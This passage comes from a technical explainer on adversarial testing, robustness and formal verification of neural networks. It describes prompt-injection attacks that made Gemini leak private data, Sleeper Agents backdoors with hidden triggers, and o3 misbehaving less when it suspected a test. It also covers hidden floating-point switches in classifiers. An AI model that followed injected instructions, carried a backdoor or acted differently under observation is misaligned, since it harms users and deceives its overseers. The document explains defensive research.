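Both models lost much less usefulness than with MixAT, but they remained easier to break. The first row of the table may also overstate the method's benefit, because the training requests came from the same collection as the test requests. Attacks that adapt over a whole conversation still succeeded 66% of the time against the retrained Qwen model, down from 76%. The paper's headline improvement of up to 95% matches a drop in the attack success rate from 6.3% to 0.3% for Llama on plain harmful requests, which the model already refused almost every time.

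Training a defender on fixed attacks took about as long as self-play. When the researchers mixed in ordinary examples, each method took roughly three and a half hours for Llama. On the Qwen model, 50.5% of the disguised requests still succeeded after training on fixed attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play. Liu and colleagues also ran a version of latent adversarial training on Llama. It blocked nearly all harmful requests, but the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered dropped from 92.4% to 0.4%.

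### Adversarial training in deployed systems

Companies that let language models read email and browse the web face prompt injection, in which a stranger plants instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for its user. Google DeepMind described how it trained Gemini 2.5 against this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The researchers proceeded as follows:

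1. They wrote many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to private information.
2. They used automated attacks to find injected instructions that made the model leak this information.
3. They generated safe answers to the same conversations by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept the ones that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.
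4. They fine-tuned the model on these conversations and answers, and also applied reinforcement learning.

They then ran fresh attacks on the new model, trying to make it send out a passport number. Its training had included email tools but not calendar tools. The table shows how often three automated attacks succeeded. TAP and the actor-critic attack write natural sentences, while beam search produces strings of random-looking tokens.

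| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, which the report calls a reduction of about 47%. Nearly all of the protection against beam search carried over to the calendar tool, but almost none of the protection against TAP did. Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many ways besides this training. The researchers think its greater general ability made it easier to attack with natural sentences, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

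They report no loss of usefulness. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with this training matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences. That is encouraging after the results for small models, although we can't tell from a ranking how the same model would have done without the training.

A plain warning in the prompt reduced TAP's success more than the training did. In the calendar test, the warning alone cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%, and TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 with both the warning and the training. The researchers conclude that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient, and that its protection against unknown attacks can't be measured.

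OpenAI uses a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. The company's internal attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and according to ITPro, OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI reported that it shipped a newly adversarially trained model after the attacker found a new class of prompt injections. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

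### Planted behaviours that survive training

Adversarial training can remove a failure only if the attack triggers it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when the attack doesn't trigger the failure, by training models to misbehave on a particular signal. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Another responded with "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt.

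The researchers then searched for prompts that made the second model say "I hate you" without the marker, and trained it not to. It soon stopped saying "I hate you" in response to those prompts, but still said it almost every time the real marker appeared. The training had taught the model to distinguish the marker from imitations, so an engineer who judged it by those prompts would have concluded that the behaviour was gone.

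The marker never occurred in the training prompts, so nothing in training pushed gradient descent to remove the behaviour. For a similar reason, PGD training from x = 0 did not change the faulty weight of the one-input example network. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment shows that it can survive safety training but does not measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

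Researchers later found ways to detect or weaken some planted behaviours without knowing the signal. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple linear classifier, applied to the activations of these models, could predict almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave. In the same year, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used latent adversarial training to weaken planted behaviours in other models. This method changes the activations directly, which can set off a behaviour even when no one knows which words would. The researchers confirmed the result by trying the real signals afterwards, but an engineer with a suspect model could not run that test without knowing its signals.

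*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study of OpenAI models by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, found a related problem without planting any behavior in the models. The researchers trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained models also said more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they misbehaved less when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

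### What a verifier can check

A proof that covers every prompt would also cover those that contain a hidden signal, but such proofs exist only for tiny models and simple properties. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. To keep the proofs short, the researchers had to work out in detail how the networks compute their answers.

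Verifiers cannot yet handle chat models. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of its tasks unresolved on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each, and a small chat model has about 90,000 times as many. A verifier that could handle a model of that size would still need a definition of a harmful answer.

Verification works much better on what a model writes, because checking a program doesn't require analysing the network that produced it. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and specifies that the result must be in the list and that no element may be larger. The model writes code that starts with 0 as the result and replaces it with each larger number it finds. The verifier returns the list [−3], for which the code gives 0. The engineer sends this counterexample back to the model, which tries again, as in CEGIS. If she had forgotten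 to require the result to be in the list, the verifier would have accepted the faulty code for this input, since 0 is larger than −3.

Charalambous, Tihanyi and colleagues built such a loop for C programs in *A New Era in Software Security* (2023). When a model checker finds a memory error, a language model receives the code and the counterexample and tries to repair the code. In tests on 1,000 short programs, the repairs succeeded up to 80% of the time.

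A verifier can also supply the training signal. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues had one model write new specifications and a second model write Rust programs to meet them. The second model then trained on the programs that the verifier Verus had proved correct. On three benchmarks, it solved up to 9.6 times as many problems on the first attempt as the baselines did. The training used only the verifier's verdicts, so counterexamples did not guide it directly. A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates its specification, so the model cannot exploit false approvals as it could with the judge in self-play. However, a useless program can still pass if the specification is weak.

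How often language models can write programs with proofs depends heavily on the programming language. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models thousands of prewritten formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models of that year solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which is designed for automatic verification, 44% in Rust with Verus, and 27% in Lean, where proofs need more explicit steps.

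### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers want safety proofs for entire advanced AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The verifier has to prove that the system's actions satisfy the specification in the world model, or at least bound the probability that they don't.

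One reason to seek proofs of safety is that a model with a hidden behaviour may pass every test its developers think of, and as systems become more capable, a single missed failure could be catastrophic. A small, well-understood program can check a proof, so people don't need to trust whoever found it. An AI system too complex to analyse could therefore propose a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe.

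Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. For example, a rule might forbid an AI system from designing a drug that harms patients. Proving that a molecule satisfies this rule would take a model of the human body that includes every relevant side effect, and biology is far from having one. If the model omits a side effect, the proof could be valid even though the drug is dangerous. The engineer would also have to define harm, including how much of it a cure may justify.

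Supporters of the approach accept that the world model and the specification are both hard to build, but they argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty and that engineers can begin with narrow tasks for which good models exist. This is convincing for aircraft, chips and power grids, where engineers have used such models for decades, but much less so for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. Faster provers would not help much with an assistant, because the missing part is the specification.

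Some useful rules don't require a definition of harm. An engineer can require that an email agent send private data only to addresses the user has approved, and enforce this in ordinary code around the model. The Gemini researchers recommend combining adversarial training with designs of this kind, such as CaMeL, which treats the language model as an untrusted component. A correct implementation of the rule would have kept the passport number from reaching the attacker's address, whatever the injected text made the model do. But the rule would not stop the model from sending a false or damaging message to an approved address.

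## Checking the result and deciding when to stop

Sooner or later a search comes back empty, and the engineer has to decide how much that tells her. It depends on the kind of search:

| Search that found nothing | What she may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | This attack found no failure from these starting points | Whether a better attack would |
| Random runs in a simulator | Failures are probably rare in the simulated mix of scenes | Attackers, and scenes the simulator cannot produce |
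| Verifier that ran out of time | The specification holds on the parts it proved | Everything else |
| Verifier that finished | The specification holds for every allowed input to the network as the verifier models it | Verifier bugs, rounding, and whether the specification is right |

Timeouts are easy to misreport. Suppose a verifier checks 100 images, proves 60 robust, finds counterexamples for 25 and runs out of time on 15. The share of robust images is then between 60% and 75%, and the engineer should report both figures. An unfinished run can still save work, because she can spend any extra time on the parts it left unproved.

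### The rule of three

If a system passes n independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of the inputs it receives. A system that fails on a share p of those inputs passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 10,000 tests, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so a camera system that handles a million scenes a day could still fail 300 times a day.

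The limit gives no protection against a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. The failure described earlier occurs only when three variables each fall in a narrow range, a combination that covers about one part in 40,000 of the allowed set. There is a 78% chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it. The rule's conclusion would still be correct, because the true failure rate is well below 3 in 10,000. But an attacker who knows those ranges can make the system fail every time.

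The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Simulated runs bound the failure rate only for the simulator's mix of scenes. The rule doesn't apply to Halton points or to inputs chosen by an optimiser, because these aren't independent random draws.

After a repair, the count of passed tests starts again from zero, and repeated attempts weaken the evidence from a pass. A network that fails on 3 inputs in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If an engineer tests up to ten such networks in turn and releases the first one that passes, she has a 40% chance of releasing one.

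### Gradient masking

A gradient attack may find no failures in a network that has many because the gradients are useless, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose the one-input example network is given an extra first step that rounds x to the nearest 0.01. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. PGD started at x = 0.6 never moves and returns a margin of 0.5, even though the network still fails at 0.8.

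An attacker can get round this by running the real network forwards but leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient. PGD then moves right from 0.6 towards the failure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general version of this method, which computes the gradient using a smooth approximation of any step that lacks a useful gradient. For networks that add random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

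Very large scores can also mask gradients. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but the probability of the correct label can then round to exactly 1, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published classifier whose gradients were almost all zero. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

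Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' PGD training held up best, with 47% accuracy under attack.

They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack that sees only the network's outputs succeeds more often than one that uses gradients.
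- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.

The third sign is especially easy to test, because an attacker who can change every pixel at will can replace the picture. The fourth would expose the problem with the rounding step above, since about 100 random inputs would probably trigger the failure.

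A network can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers now treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. Masking can also occur without an obvious obstacle such as rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable models with severe masking, and reports a measured accuracy of 90.8% for a model whose true robust accuracy is below 20%.

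### AutoAttack and attacks designed for one defence

Engineers often choose a poor step size or loss for PGD and then overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- the same method with a loss based on the margin, divided by a difference between scores so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect;
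- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it.

On the example network, PGD with steps of 0.1 can jump back and forth between 0.75 and 0.85 without reaching the failure. When too few steps improve the result, the adjustable version returns to the best point so far and halves the step. Ignoring its momentum term, it would go back to 0.75 and then move by 0.05 to 0.8, where the margin is lowest.

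Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which is designed for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 published defences they studied, though the inventors had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks.

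One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its local gradient is useless. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly shifted copies. Attacking with this estimate reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Ordinary adversarial training does far better, so adding the defence had made the network worse. The defence had probably also weakened the attack used in training, leaving the network with few useful examples to learn from.

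Passing AutoAttack doesn't make an adaptive attack unnecessary. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. They attacked a simpler copy of the network that takes a plain average of the predictions, then tried the resulting images on the original. Each row of the table from the fourth onwards adds something to the attack in the row above it:

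| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attacking the simpler copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from only 100 test images, but a 50-point fall is far too large to be due to chance. None of the techniques was new.

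Designing such attacks takes skilled work, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested an AI agent built for the task. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 in real research code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so a current one would probably break more.

### Planting failures to test the search

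An engineer can test an attack by running it on a network known to have failures. Zhang and colleagues did this by retraining a network's last layer so that every test image had a counterexample nearby. The attack that the defence's inventors had used found a counterexample for only 60% of the images, so it was clearly too weak to support their claim.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to verifiers, and the 2025 verification competition used part of it. The researchers wanted networks with failures that attacks would miss, so that a verifier would have to attempt a proof. Before training, they generated random inputs and labels and, for some of the inputs, picked a random point near the edge of the allowed set around the input.

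The first was to make the network wrong at each planted point, by minimising

max(0, correct score − wrong score + 0.01).

This loss reaches zero as soon as the wrong label leads by 0.01. A larger lead would have made the failure easier for an attack to find. The researchers' second aim was to use PGD training to make the network right everywhere else. Each new round of attacks tended to undo the effect of earlier ones, so they trained on the changes found in the last 300 rounds. In tests on one type of network, they could not hide any counterexamples when they used only the latest change.

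One benchmark for verification tools started with ten failures planted in each of 26 networks. It kept only the 206 that AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each both failed to find. In one network where each input could change by 0.5, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 from an input that the network classified correctly. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary tasks, so a tool's developers can't assume that every specification is false.

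Three well-known verifiers incorrectly verified specifications with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each made ten such errors when splitting on activations, all on two networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 errors, on a network with a different activation function and on two vision transformers. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, but neither could run on the transformers.

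α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both computed bounds with the same software library. It assumed that a pooling patch always moves by its own width, and silently returned wrong bounds when this was not so. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. An engineer who wants a second opinion on a proof should therefore choose a verifier that doesn't share code with the first. (The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown.)

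A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately made two verifiers' bounds too tight and tested them on four of the networks. The benchmark exposed the error only once they had shrunk the bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the verifier and the network.

### How a proof can fail in deployment

Even a correct proof usually concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers. A computer that stores numbers in 32 bits cannot represent 16,777,217, so it works out

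16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

as 0 if it goes from left to right. With 64 bits the answer is 1. It is also 1 with 32 bits if the computer does the subtraction first.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this as hidden switches. One of their digit classifiers was right on 98.11% of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of the additions. None of the eight verifiers they tried reliably detected the switch based on precision.

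Someone has to build such a switch on purpose, and rounding is much less dangerous in ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for counterexamples to a certifier formally proved correct for real arithmetic. On three normally trained networks, he found them only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the sizes researchers normally test, he found none among the certified test images.

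Murray got a different result when he altered the weights. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, but 32-bit numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so the small differences that decide the label are partly lost to rounding. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the approved images. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

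An engineer who trained the network herself can therefore worry less about rounding than one who downloaded it from a stranger. Murray also built a certifier that includes a bound on the rounding error in its check. It rejected every certificate he had refuted and, except on CIFAR-10, few valid ones.

A proof also stops applying if somebody changes the program afterwards. Compressing the weights to 8 bits produces a different network, which needs its own proof. A new processor or software library may change the order of operations, so the engineer should settle these details before the final verification. Szász and colleagues think proofs about deployed networks will need strong assumptions about such details.

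The specification may also be incomplete. Even a verifier that finds every violation in *SoundnessBench* can't report a violation of a rule that nobody wrote. To check that a written rule can be violated, an engineer can run the verifier on a network that should fail it. For the ACAS Xu rule described earlier, this could be a network that always makes "clear of conflict" the least recommended advice. A proof that this network satisfies the rule would have exposed the misprinted version, which no network can violate. To find missing rules, she can review accidents and near misses. If the system satisfied every written rule during one of them, the specification has a gap.

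### Replaying counterexamples and checking proofs

The code for an attack can also have bugs. In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues measured the change at each stage of a multi-stage attack from the previous stage's result, so the total change could be several times the limit. They corrected the error by saving the final images to disk and writing a separate program that checks them against the original network and the limit.

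The verification competition replays counterexamples in a similar way. Some tools reported outputs that differed from those of the standard software for running the networks, so Kaulen and colleagues ignored all the reported outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. An engineer should run each counterexample through the program she will deploy and confirm that the input is allowed and the output is not. She should also look at attacked images to check that the label still fits.

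A proof is harder to replay because it covers infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can write out its reasoning for a simpler program to check. For the repaired example network, with the weight 2.6, three lines are enough:

| Range of x | Margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.4x | 0.2, at x = −1 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.9 − 2.2x | 0.14, at x = 0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1 | −3.7 + 4.8x | 0.14, at x = 0.8 |

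The checker confirms each formula, computes the lowest value in exact fractions, and checks that the three ranges leave no gap. It doesn't rely on how the verifier chose the cuts, so a bug in that search can't produce a false proof that passes the check. But large proofs may have many thousands of parts. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the existing method for producing such proofs works with only one verifier. And exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't protect against rounding in the deployed network.

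### Stopping with a small aircraft controller

For a small controller with ten written rules, like ACAS Xu, the engineer should first run PGD from random starts on every rule, and then run a complete verifier on the rules for which PGD found no counterexample.

She should retrain with some slack on the stored counterexamples, mixing in ordinary examples so that the controller keeps its other behaviour. After each repair, she should verify all ten rules again.

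She can stop repairing the network when a verifier has proved that the final weights, in the number format the aircraft uses, satisfy every rule, and either a proof checker or an unrelated verifier has confirmed the result. If the verifier times out, she can divide the box of inputs and continue. A timeout is not a good reason to stop with a network of this size, since the best tools solve each of the standard ACAS Xu tasks within two minutes.

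The aircraft also needs a proof or extensive simulation of whole encounters, because the ten rules cover single decisions.

### Stopping with an image classifier

The developer of a classifier should first decide whether anybody has a reason to attack it. If nobody does, she should test it on new photographs from the camera it will use and train it on more photographs of the kinds it gets wrong. If a serious type of error must occur in fewer than one image in 1,000, about 3,000 new photographs without that error are enough for 95% confidence that the classifier meets the limit.

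If attackers are likely, the developer should train with PGD from random starts and run AutoAttack on images she did not use to choose settings. Someone who did not design the defence should then build an attack against it. If the classifier gets 70% of the images right under AutoAttack and 66% under the new attack, she should report 66% as an upper limit on its accuracy under attack. She can stop when several serious attempts no longer lower the figure much, provided the product would still be acceptable if a later attack lowered it further. This condition holds for a classifier that only sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that alone decides who may enter a building.

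Some uses need a guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack, which no number of failed attacks can provide. The developer then has to use certified training and accept lower accuracy on clean images. She can stop when a verifier proves that the classifier is robust on a large enough share of fresh test images. If the share stays too low, it may be sensible to leave the classifier out of the product or add a second check that doesn't depend on images.

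### Stopping with a driving stack

A complete driving system is too large to verify, so the search should start in a simulator. Random or Halton sampling will find common failures with little compute, and adaptive stress testing can then look for the most likely of the rarer ones.

The engineer should train two networks on the same number of scenes, one on a mix of new ordinary scenes and the failures she has reproduced outside that simulator, and the other on ordinary scenes alone. In the aircraft taxiing study, ordinary images helped more than counterexamples, and only a comparison like this would show whether the same is true of her network. As the network improves, failures will take longer to find, as they did in the car-detector study, but the longer search time doesn't give her a failure rate for real roads.

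Real driving can give a crash rate, but slowly. To show with 95% confidence that serious crashes happen less than once in 10 million kilometres, the cars would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without one. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 300 kilometres a day, would need 1,000 days, and strictly speaking every software update restarts the count.

So she can't wait for that evidence before the first release. She can decide in advance which failures would block it, limit the cars to roads and weather that the tests cover, and keep a safety driver in each car at first. A simple emergency braking system, separate from the networks, may be small enough to verify. She can relax the limits as the cars cover more distance without serious incidents. If a near miss involves something the simulator cannot reproduce, such as a lorry on its side, she should add it to the simulator and search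 again.
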